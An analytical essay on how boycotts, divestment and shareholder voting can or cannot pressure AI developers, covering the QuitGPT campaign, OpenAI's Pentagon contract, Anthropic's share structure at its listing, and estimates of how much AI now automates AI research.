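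On 27 February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to stop using its products. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, reports that the deal is worth up to $200 million and that users accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's position.

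The campaign soon claimed 1.5 million participants. Common Dreams described them as people who had cancelled their subscriptions or stopped using ChatGPT, but according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*, the count also included people who had signed up on the website or shared a boycott message. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gives a later figure of 2.5 million, which also combines cancellations, pledges and posts. Even 2.5 million is only about 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. By June the campaign claimed four million participants.

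The organisers estimate far fewer actual cancellations. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information, they say they directly caused more than 200,000, a figure Psst.org did not verify. If each of those subscribers had paid $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of its annualised revenue of roughly $20 billion at the end of 2025. The organisers also claim to have reduced the company's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, so they probably multiplied the lost revenue by some ratio of the company's valuation to its sales.

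The most widely repeated evidence that people left ChatGPT is an estimate from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls rose 295% from Friday 27 to Saturday 28 February, compared with a usual daily change of 9%. One-star reviews rose 775% on the same day. The boycott organisers' own figure for uninstalls, "almost 600%", is about twice Sensor Tower's.

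A percentage rise in uninstalls doesn't show how many people left. If one user in a thousand normally removes the app each day, a 295% rise brings that to about four in a thousand. Lee's figures for active users are more useful. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend decline. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

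Claude's gains were clearer than ChatGPT's losses. Claude became the top app in Apple's American store, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its in-app revenue rose by 28% on 27 February and 25% the next day, so some of the new users were paying. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large. Claude had also been climbing the store's rankings before the dispute. It ranked 124th in late January, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it entered the top ten after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

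OpenAI's growth later in the year makes any lasting loss hard to find. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that its revenue was running at over $40 billion a year. If growth was steady from the end of 2025, OpenAI replaced the $48 million from the cancelled subscriptions in about half a day. When the campaign claimed its four million, Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* still described the chatbot as enormously popular and called QuitGPT unlikely to slow AI adoption by itself.

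### What OpenAI changed and why

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the contract language that the company published on 28 February and the additions it announced on 2 March. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes | No change |
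| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Intelligence agencies | No specific exclusion | The Pentagon affirms that agencies such as the NSA will not use the system without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No change |

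The clause on purchased data closed a gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that the original text covered only private information, so the Pentagon might have used location records, browsing histories or financial data bought from brokers. But the new text prohibits "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, which leaves it unclear whether information collected by accident or for another purpose is covered. When Axios reported the change on 3 March, the two sides had not formally signed it. The Intercept (2026) thought OpenAI's muddled statements that week raised further doubts about how far it would go to satisfy the government.

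The timing fits the claim that the boycott caused the amendment. Uninstalls jumped on Saturday, and Altman announced the changes on Monday. Axios reports that he approached Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to rework the contract, so OpenAI appears to have initiated the change. But critics, journalists and employees were also pressuring OpenAI during the same three days.

Public criticism of the contract's wording is the best-supported explanation for the amendment. Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions about the contract on X, and a report carried by Space War describes the amendment as a response to growing scepticism about the deal's safeguards. The changes also match the critics' objections more closely than the boycott's demands. QuitGPT wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to big technology companies' political funds, and the company to refuse any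 use of its AI for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI's new clauses dealt only with surveillance, and the organisers have continued the boycott.

Employees probably mattered too. Altman told them on the Monday that he should not have rushed the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He posted the message internally before sharing it publicly, which suggests he was worried about losing their trust. The QuitGPT organisers themselves give some credit to employee pressure. An engineer who resigns can be harder to replace than thousands of subscribers, and OpenAI's rivals were eager to hire.

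There is less evidence that pressure from Congress led to the change. Neither Axios nor OpenAI mentions Congress in describing it, and three days over a weekend left little time for hearings or legislation. Executives could still have been trying to prevent an inquiry. The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree. It had just lost Anthropic as a supplier, and an official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. If the official was right, the Pentagon gave up nothing it wanted by accepting the amendment.

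The boycott probably contributed by drawing more attention to the criticism, which is how King found that boycotts usually work. The lost subscriptions are very unlikely to have been decisive. Since the Pentagon was willing to accept the new wording, even mild pressure could have been enough. The campaign's demand about political donations would have required Brockman to give up something he evidently valued, and he has not promised to meet it.

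### Whether customers have somewhere to go

QuitGPT's organisers thought OpenAI was vulnerable because it was losing money and market share and its users had alternatives. They recommended several other chatbots, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and advised against Musk's Grok. Lee notes that Claude had recently added a feature for importing a user's saved information, which makes switching easier. A university or company has more to move, but its departure can have a much larger effect. The organisers say one person in Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. That contract would be worth about the same as 4,200 individual subscriptions at $20 a month.

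Customers also need a rival that behaves differently. Farrant describes Anthropic as the last major AI firm that had not yet supplied its technology to a new internal military network. Someone who left ChatGPT for Gemini because of OpenAI's military work may therefore have moved to another military supplier.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, instead calls for a public boycott of the whole technology because, he argues, the leading developers are knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent. His boycott would target practices that all developers share, but people who joined it would have to give up generative AI altogether, a much bigger sacrifice than changing apps.

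Researchers disagree about whether customers will continue to have rival developers to choose from. Legal scholars such as Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a leading model is expensive but answering one more question costs very little, so the biggest firm can spread its costs over the most users. It may also collect more data from those users, build a better model and attract more users.

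Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that although building the best model is enormously expensive, matching it six months later costs a small fraction as much, and many of the followers' models are free. They also argue that user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve their models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. They accept that only three or four firms compete at the very front.

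If Goldstein and Salib are right, a customer can usually leave for a model about as good as the one they were using six months earlier. That is good enough for drafting emails, but probably not for defending a bank against hackers. Their argument also assumes that competitors can learn from what the leading developer does. A developer that kept its best system for its own research would be harder to copy, and its customers could not compare that system with anything. Competition would still discipline the products it sold, but the company might no longer care most about those products.

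### What a free user's departure costs

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and OpenAI has to pay for the computing behind every answer they receive. Losing a free user may therefore save it money. Suppose a free user costs a developer $6 a year in computing and brings in $3 from advertising, and that one in twenty eventually takes out a subscription that earns the developer $100 after costs. The chance of a subscription is worth $5 on average, so the user is worth $2 a year:

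3 + 5 − 6 = 2

A committed opponent who would never have subscribed costs the developer a net $3 a year, so the developer saves $3 million a year if a million such people leave. But if advertising brought in more than $6 per user in this example, the developer would lose money on every departure, including those of people who would never pay. Advertising could therefore give free users some of the financial leverage that paying subscribers already have.

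Free users also have value that this sum leaves out. Large user numbers help a developer raise money and attract advertisers, and people who use a chatbot at home may ask for it at work. A well-publicised fall in users can therefore harm the developer even when it cuts costs. QuitGPT's app-store figures don't distinguish free users from subscribers, but the headlines they produced didn't depend on that distinction.

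### From firms that need revenue to a firm that doesn't

King found that boycotts work through reputation more than through sales, so they might still influence a developer that no longer needed customers' money but wanted a good name. But a damaged reputation hurts a company mostly through other people, such as investors who pay less for its shares, recruits who go elsewhere and politicians who become hostile. A developer with a large reserve, and with AI systems that do its engineers' work, would have less to fear from investors and recruits but would still have to worry about hostile politicians.

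Of the firms studied, Tesla is the most similar to a financially independent AI developer, because it could absorb a very large loss of sales. But it is a single company with an unusual chief executive.

King said in 2017 that, with so many boycotts competing for attention, a target might do better to wait until the public moves on. This advice is more useful to rich companies, because a firm with two years of cash can usually afford to wait and one that doesn't need revenue always can.

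The success rate of about 25% is hard to apply to an AI developer that no longer needs customers' or investors' money, because the rate includes both withdrawn advertisements and costly policy changes as concessions. Such a developer might still rewrite a contract clause or apologise for a clumsy announcement, since it would give up almost nothing by doing so. None of these boycotts tested a demand comparable to delaying a system that the developer's founders have spent years trying to build.

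## Studies of investor exit, and founders who cannot be outvoted

In King's study, boycotts threatened companies partly by lowering their share prices. Investors can do this more directly by selling their shares. But selling shares takes no money out of the company, so the lower price affects managers only if it harms them or the company.

### How a falling share price reaches managers

A lower share price makes new capital more expensive, because the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. A company that isn't selling shares doesn't pay this cost, whoever controls it.

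A lower share price also makes it harder to pay people in shares. Suppose an engineer receives 4,000 shares a year, worth $400,000 at $100 each. If the price halves, the company must issue another 4,000 shares or risk losing the engineer. Buying a start-up for $10 billion in shares would take 200 million shares instead of 100 million. Even founders who cannot be outvoted are worse off, because their existing shares are worth less and each new share reduces their part of the profits. A company can avoid much of this dilution by paying in cash, and a developer whose AI does its engineering has fewer engineers to keep.

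Finally, managers may lose their jobs. A low share price makes it cheaper for an outsider to buy control, as happened with some of the oil companies Jensen studied, and unhappy shareholders may vote the directors out. Majority voting control protects managers from both threats, but a large cash reserve doesn't.

| What a lower share price does | If the firm raises no new money | If founders hold most of the votes | If both are true |
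|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new capital dearer | No effect | Still matters | No effect |
| Makes pay and acquisitions dearer, and founders poorer | Still matters | Still matters | Still matters |
| Threatens managers' jobs | Still matters | Little effect | Little effect |

Pressure on pay and personal wealth can influence managers before anyone sells. Admati and Pfleiderer (2009), in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*, modelled a large shareholder who learns privately what a manager is doing and can sell before others find out. A manager whose pay depends on the share price has a reason to avoid conduct that would make the shareholder sell. But this shareholder sells to protect an investment, so the threat restrains managers who waste money more than managers who profit by harming outsiders.

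### How much selling moves the price

The campaign against apartheid is the best-known case of divestment. From the 1970s, American universities, churches and public pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Teoh, Welch and Wazzan measured the effect with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return predicted from the wider market's movement. They looked at announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and corporate withdrawals, and found little discernible effect on the companies and banks involved or on South African financial markets. They concluded that the campaign had mostly moved shares from investors who cared about apartheid to investors who didn't.

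Lenders did more damage to South Africa. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan refused to renew its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. In September the government suspended repayment of much of the country's foreign debt. The banks were mainly worried about getting their money back rather than protesting, but their exit shows that withdrawing loans can hurt much more than selling shares.

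Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modeled how many investors must leave before a polluting company reforms. When some investors refuse to hold polluters' shares, the rest have to hold more of them. This concentrates their risk, so they buy only at a lower price, which raises the polluters' cost of capital. A polluter reforms if the higher cost of capital would exceed the cost of cleaning up. The paper estimated that investors holding more than 20% of invested money would have to shun polluters before any reformed, and that those who actually did held at most 10%.

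Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, are more pessimistic. They calculate the rise in the cost of capital from three inputs: the fraction of money that shuns the targeted firms, those firms' share of the market, and the correlation between their returns and everyone else's. In a standard model of portfolio choice, these combine roughly as

rise in cost of capital = P × d × (1 − ρ²) × γ / (1 − γ)

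Here P is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, d is the targeted firms' share of the market, ρ is the correlation and γ is the fraction of money that leaves. The last term compares the money that leaves with the money that stays, which has to absorb the shares sold. The term in ρ is small when the two groups of shares rise and fall together, because a tiny gain is then enough to make investors swap one for the other.

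Berk and van Binsbergen put γ at under 2% and d at about a quarter. With an illustrative P of 6% and ρ of 0.93, the formula gives 0.41 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with their own baseline result of 0.44. The table changes only how much money leaves.

| Fraction of money that leaves | Rise in cost of capital | Extra cost per year on $10 billion of new capital |
|---|---|---|
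| 2% | 0.4 basis points | $0.4 million |
| 20% | 5 basis points | $5 million |
| 50% | 20 basis points | $20 million |
| 83% | 99 basis points | $99 million |

With these inputs, the 20% in the Heinkel model would be enough to sway only firms that could reform at almost no cost. Van Binsbergen said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Engagement Better Than Divestment for Dirty Companies* that a 1% effect would require 85% of the market, which agrees with the last row. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk put the effect at only 8 basis points, even using a trade group's much higher estimate of how much money follows ethical rules.

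They also checked the prediction against prices. When companies entered or left the FTSE USA 4 Good index, which the largest social index fund tracks, their share prices and cost of capital hardly changed.

The formula describes a large, diversified group of targets. For a single AI developer, which is harder to replace in a portfolio, the same model multiplies the result by the square of the ratio of its shares' volatility to the market's. For example, a developer might make up 2% of the market and have shares that are four times as volatile as the market, with a correlation of 0.5. If 2% of money shuns the developer, its cost of capital rises by about 3 basis points. If 20% does, the rise is 36 basis points, and investors who had required a 10% return would value the company about 3.5% lower, which is a real loss but one that an AI company's shares can suffer on an ordinary day.

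### Evidence that the effect is larger

Some studies of actual returns find bigger differences. *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) cites research in which firms with environmental, social and governance scores one standard deviation lower had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher. That is about 1.6% a year, hundreds of times the Berk and van Binsbergen baseline. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies also had higher expected returns than comparable firms, and that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer of their shares.

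These companies may have higher returns because some investors avoid them, but investors may also demand a higher return because they expect lawsuits or new regulations. Hong and Kacperczyk thought litigation risk was part of the explanation. Whatever the cause, tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes. They earn plenty of cash and seldom need to issue shares, so a high cost of capital has little effect on them.

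Event studies can also miss effects that build up slowly or that investors saw coming, and campaigners may not be aiming at the share price. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in a report on fossil fuel divestment, argued that the direct financial effects are small and that stigma matters more, because it can lead to restrictive laws. Boycotts work through reputation in a similar way. Divestment could therefore still affect a company that never needs to sell another share, if politicians pay attention.

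### Divestment that backfires

Raising a company's cost of capital might even worsen its conduct. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how companies' environmental impact changes when their cost of capital changes. Firms that were already green barely changed their impact when capital became cheaper, but heavy polluters, or "brown" firms, polluted significantly more when it became more expensive.

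If a brown firm emits a million tonnes a year and a green one emits 10,000, a 1% change at the brown firm equals the green firm's entire emissions. Hartzmark and Shue say sustainable investors focus too much on percentage reductions. A brown firm that makes a small, hard-won improvement usually stays on the exclusion list, so it gets no reward.

Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, in *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022), suggest that investors could hold the firms in a dirty industry that take corrective action, instead of excluding the whole industry. This would give companies a reason to improve, which blanket exclusion doesn't. With an AI developer, investors could, for instance, buy its shares if it accepted outside inspection and sell them if it stopped.

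No one knows whether a higher cost of capital would make an AI developer more dangerous. A developer short of money could cut slow, expensive safety testing or release a model early to bring in revenue. It could also train fewer large models, which would reduce the danger if the danger comes from training them. We can't tell from emissions data which effect would be larger. A developer with enough cash for years would have little reason to respond in either way.

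### Leaving versus voting

In the model by Broccardo and colleagues, investors who stay can vote on what the company does. Voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about harm to others, while leaving does so only if everybody cares a great deal.

Suppose, for example, that a company causes $100 million of harm that it could prevent for $40 million. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would pay $40 of that cost. She cares about other people's money only a millionth as much as her own, but prevention would leave everyone together $60 million better off, which is worth $60 to her. Since that is more than her $40 share of the cost, she would vote to prevent the harm if her vote decided the matter. If she sells instead, somebody else buys her shares and the company goes on causing the harm.

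If most investors are purely selfish, they vote for the harmful option, and leaving is then more effective than voting, although neither strategy generally reaches the best outcome. The result also assumes that shareholders' votes can change the decision. When founders hold a majority of the votes, they decide the outcome of any vote, however responsible or selfish the outside shareholders are.

Berk and van Binsbergen also prefer voting to selling, because an investor who sells in protest usually passes the votes to someone who cares less. They suggest that responsible investors buy shares and vote them, or fund worthwhile projects that would otherwise get no money. They don't expect much from refusing to fund a profitable project, since others will fund it.

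### Meta in 2022

In 2022 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta but held more than half the votes, through shares with ten votes each, so outside shareholders could not remove him. They had repeatedly supported proposals to end this arrangement, but the proposals failed.

Meta's share price fell from about $336 at the end of 2021 to $89 in early November 2022. It dropped 26% on one day in February, after the company reported slower growth and said that Apple's new privacy rules would cost it around $10 billion in sales that year. It fell another 25% on 27 October, just after Zuckerberg defended plans to spend even more on data centres and on the metaverse, his project for virtual worlds. Two days before Meta reported its results that month, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking the company to cut spending.

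| Gerstner's request in October 2022 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on staff by at least 20% | Announced 21,000 job cuts by March 2023, about 24% of its workforce |
| Cut capital spending by $5 billion, to $25 billion a year | Spent about $28 billion in 2023, after first planning $34–39 billion |
| Limit metaverse investment to $5 billion a year | The division's operating loss rose from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023 |

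The October crash in Meta's share price may not have caused its job cuts. Meta announced the first 11,000 on 9 November, less than two weeks later, but Zuckerberg had already announced a hiring freeze in September. Meta's revenue was also shrinking for the first time, which would have been a reason to cut costs even without the crash. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet announced large layoffs that winter too, as pandemic growth ended and interest rates rose. When Meta announced a second round in March 2023, its share price had more than doubled from its low.

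The fall in Meta's share price most likely made the cuts faster and deeper. Meta was buying back its own shares in 2022, so a higher cost of capital can't have been the main reason, and nobody could dismiss Zuckerberg. That leaves employees' pay and Zuckerberg's personal wealth. Employees' shares had lost most of their value, and his own had lost roughly $80 billion.

Zuckerberg gave way on staffing but not on the metaverse, which fits the earlier rule for a controller who owns only part of the firm. He evidently valued the metaverse more than keeping several thousand extra employees. Gerstner's requests were also all about shareholders' money. A campaign over harm to the public would have asked Meta to give up profit, and the investors who cheered the layoffs might well have opposed it.

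### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. It charged $83 a share, above its expected range of $70–78. Hindustan Times reports that the offering covered 980 million shares, of which about 956 million were new, and raised $81.3 billion. *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the banks then used an option to buy additional shares, which took the offering to $93.5 billion. With the suppliers' $26 billion, the total was $119.5 billion (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). The option's proceeds, about $12 billion, add to the reserve described in the section on company accounts.

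Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong when they opened at $111.50. The Korea Times reports that small investors traded about $772 million of them that day, the most for any debut since Vanda Research began keeping track in 2012. The company had set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

An investor who refused on principle to buy at $83 therefore left the shares to a buyer who could sell them for a third more the next morning. If objectors had somehow pushed the offer price down by a tenth, to $74.70, Anthropic would have needed to issue about 106 million more shares to raise the same money. That is less than 1% of the company, a small dilution for a board to accept for a decision it cared about.

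The day before trading began, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The next day, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and others gathered at the Nasdaq exchange in New York. Police arrested four people from the group Stop AI who had blocked the entrance.

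The protesters wanted AI regulated and were not trying to deter investors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement and said of investors, "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest" (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*). Participants told KTVU that they hoped the new Congress would regulate the industry (*Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

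### The share price after the listing

The price swung widely in the first two weeks, and the reports mostly link the movements to the AI industry as a whole.

| Date | Share price | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed just over $97 | American share indexes fell to seven-month lows |
| 20 November | About $87 | Nvidia and other technology shares also fell |
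| 24 November | Below $83 for the first time, after a 6.6% fall | Investors sold AI shares generally |
| 3 December | Closed at a record $121.04 | Nasdaq announced after the close that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 |
| 4 December | About $117 in overnight trading | The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was nearly 20% short of its revenue target |

Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggested that the company's governance and the supply of shares helped explain the early fall. But investors paid over 45% more nine days after the low, when they had no more say than before, which is hard to explain if they had wanted a discount for having so little say. Price movements this large would also hide a protest. By the earlier calculation, the departure of 2% of investors would lower the price by only about 0.3%, which no manager could distinguish from the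 other movements.

Index funds weaken exit further because they buy whatever is in the index. Anthropic enters the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, and *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that funds tracking the index will have to buy more than $12 billion of the shares. A campaign that persuaded other investors to sell $12 billion of shares in December would only supply shares that these funds have to buy anyway. The funds would then have to hold the shares whatever Anthropic did, as long as it stayed in the index.

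### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five kinds of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on matters put to all shareholders | No |
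| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Class F share decides votes on shareholder proposals, most mergers and the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Its weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues new shares, so raising money doesn't dilute it. The founders each have one vote on how to use it, so four people can decide, as Protos points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't agree, the share generally follows the way the public votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the result "regardless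 of how they vote".

Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Based on the market value in late November, that is roughly 1.8% of the company each and 12% for all seven. In the section on company accounts, losing a fifth of its revenue cost Anthropic about $9 billion a year net. One founder would bear about $160 million of that, and a deciding group of four about $640 million. For someone who has pledged to give away 80% of a stake worth over $20 billion, these may not be large sums. The founders' financial interest could shrink much further, since they could give away nearly all their shares and still control the vote.

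The arrangement is an extreme version of a common one. According to Lichtenberg, who cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class also beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. Perhaps founder control helps companies, or perhaps only the most promising founders can get investors to accept it. Either way, investors who buy on past returns have no reason to insist on voting rights.

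Founder control can end. If fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F share disappears. Even then, shareholders would not gain control quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then split into three groups serving three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers, and the trust would normally keep its right to choose most directors.

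### Protection for safety decisions, or from accountability

Going public can push a company towards recklessness. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried at the time of the listing that Anthropic would face more pressure to stay ahead of its competitors. Suppose it found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and held it back for three months while rivals released theirs. If the share price fell by 20%, shareholders in an ordinary company might replace the managers with people who promised to release the model. Anthropic's shareholders couldn't do that, so the model would stay held back, even though each founder would be nearly $6 billion poorer on paper.

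The argument for giving founders voting control is that it lets them resist business pressure, and Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would not bend to such pressure. Research on divestment supports part of this argument. Most investors who move a share price want returns, so a founder who ignores the price will ignore demands for profit more often than demands for caution.

But the founders' votes protect any decision they make. If they alarmed shareholders by letting AI systems design successor systems with less supervision, the same 20% fall would change just as little. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the company's warning that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders. Amodei's promise is about his own conduct. The law on public benefit corporations requires directors to balance profit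 against the company's stated mission, but lets them judge the balance.

Shareholders might also have been more cautious than the founders, out of self-interest. Suppose a fund that owns the whole market has 2% of its money in Anthropic. A gamble that raised Anthropic's value by 10% would add 0.2% to the fund. If the gamble also reduced the value of everything else by more than about 0.2%, through a cyberattack or a financial panic, the fund would lose money. A fund that cared only about its own clients should vote against such a gamble. In practice index funds usually side with management, so nobody knew whether this check would work when Anthropic removed it.

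The trust is the remaining check on the founders inside the company. Its members, who have no financial stake, include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They could replace most of the board, and a new board could dismiss Amodei. So the trustees can, at least on paper, make the threat of removal that shareholders can't make under founder control. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and on his reading the founders could overrule it with the employees' help.

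He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone, because the rest of the industry would have to slow down too. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company will take as long as it needs. The two positions would conflict if a model looked unsafe and a rival was about to release one just as good. Outside shareholders could not force the decision either way, and the trustees could do so only by replacing directors.

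## Measurements of what AI labour earns and saves for its owner

A founder who can't be outvoted still has to pay for chips, and so far the money has come from customers, investors or another business. AI systems could supply it instead if their work were valuable enough to their owner. They can cut the owner's costs, speed up its research or earn money from other people. Nearly all the income from AI systems so far has come from selling access to them, and a boycott would threaten that income.

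### What replacing people could save

Staff are a small part of a leading developer's costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $10 billion a year on salaries and other overheads. Its computing bill for the year to September 2027 is $70.7 billion. If AI did every employee's work for free, the saving would cover about a seventh of that bill.

AI labour also costs its owner money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher there was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own cost is lower because list prices include a profit. If computing cost it 15 cents per dollar of sales, as it cost Anthropic in the first half of the year, $600 of use would cost about $90. But a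 developer short of capacity could have sold that computing to a customer, so using it in-house means giving up the full $600 in sales.

Research that makes training more efficient could save more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A developer could therefore match today's model next year with about a third of the computing. But a developer that depends on customers will lose them to rivals with better models, so developers put the saving into more training. They also remain bound by their existing commitments to buy computing.

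### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. "Led" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of the work, but none was at AL5.

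Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. The 26% is a share of the work, and that work's share of the cost or the value may differ. If the work also took 26% of researchers' time and Claude did it instantly, research would go about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35), though supervision would reduce the gain. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck.

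OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in its research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a researcher to step in at least once. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

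Outside researchers are cautious about figures like these. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and thought its staff survey on AI use was weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing data are mainly benchmarks, which may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds in *When AI Builds AI* that new data may not resolve the disagreement between experts who expect acceleration and those who expect a plateau, because they make different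 assumptions about how AI research works.

Few results include a cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that agents using about $18,000 of computing closed 97% of a performance gap on a research problem, while two human researchers closed 23%. The $18,000 would pay for about nine working days of a researcher who costs $500,000 a year, so the agents cost roughly as much as people and got much further. But the problem had a numerical score, which suits agents because they can try many approaches and keep whatever raises it, and deciding which problem to fund is harder to score.

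### Why faster research doesn't yet sustain itself

If AI makes research faster and the research makes better AI, the process might keep speeding up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities progress ever faster without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training computing. Their condition for it multiplies three numbers:

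r × e × c > 1

The return to research, r, is how much more efficient AI algorithms become when research effort rises. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets r at 1. The response of capabilities to efficiency, c, is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The third number, e, is how much extra research effort one more point on the index provides. There is almost no direct evidence for the value of e, but the condition holds only if it is above about 0.15, or 15% per point.

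If algorithms become 10% more efficient, the next model gains about 0.6 points by these figures. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by about 10%, which makes algorithms another 10% more efficient, and the process continues. If each point adds only 9%, the first 10% gain in efficiency leads to a second of about 5.5%, then a third of 3%, and the effect dies out.

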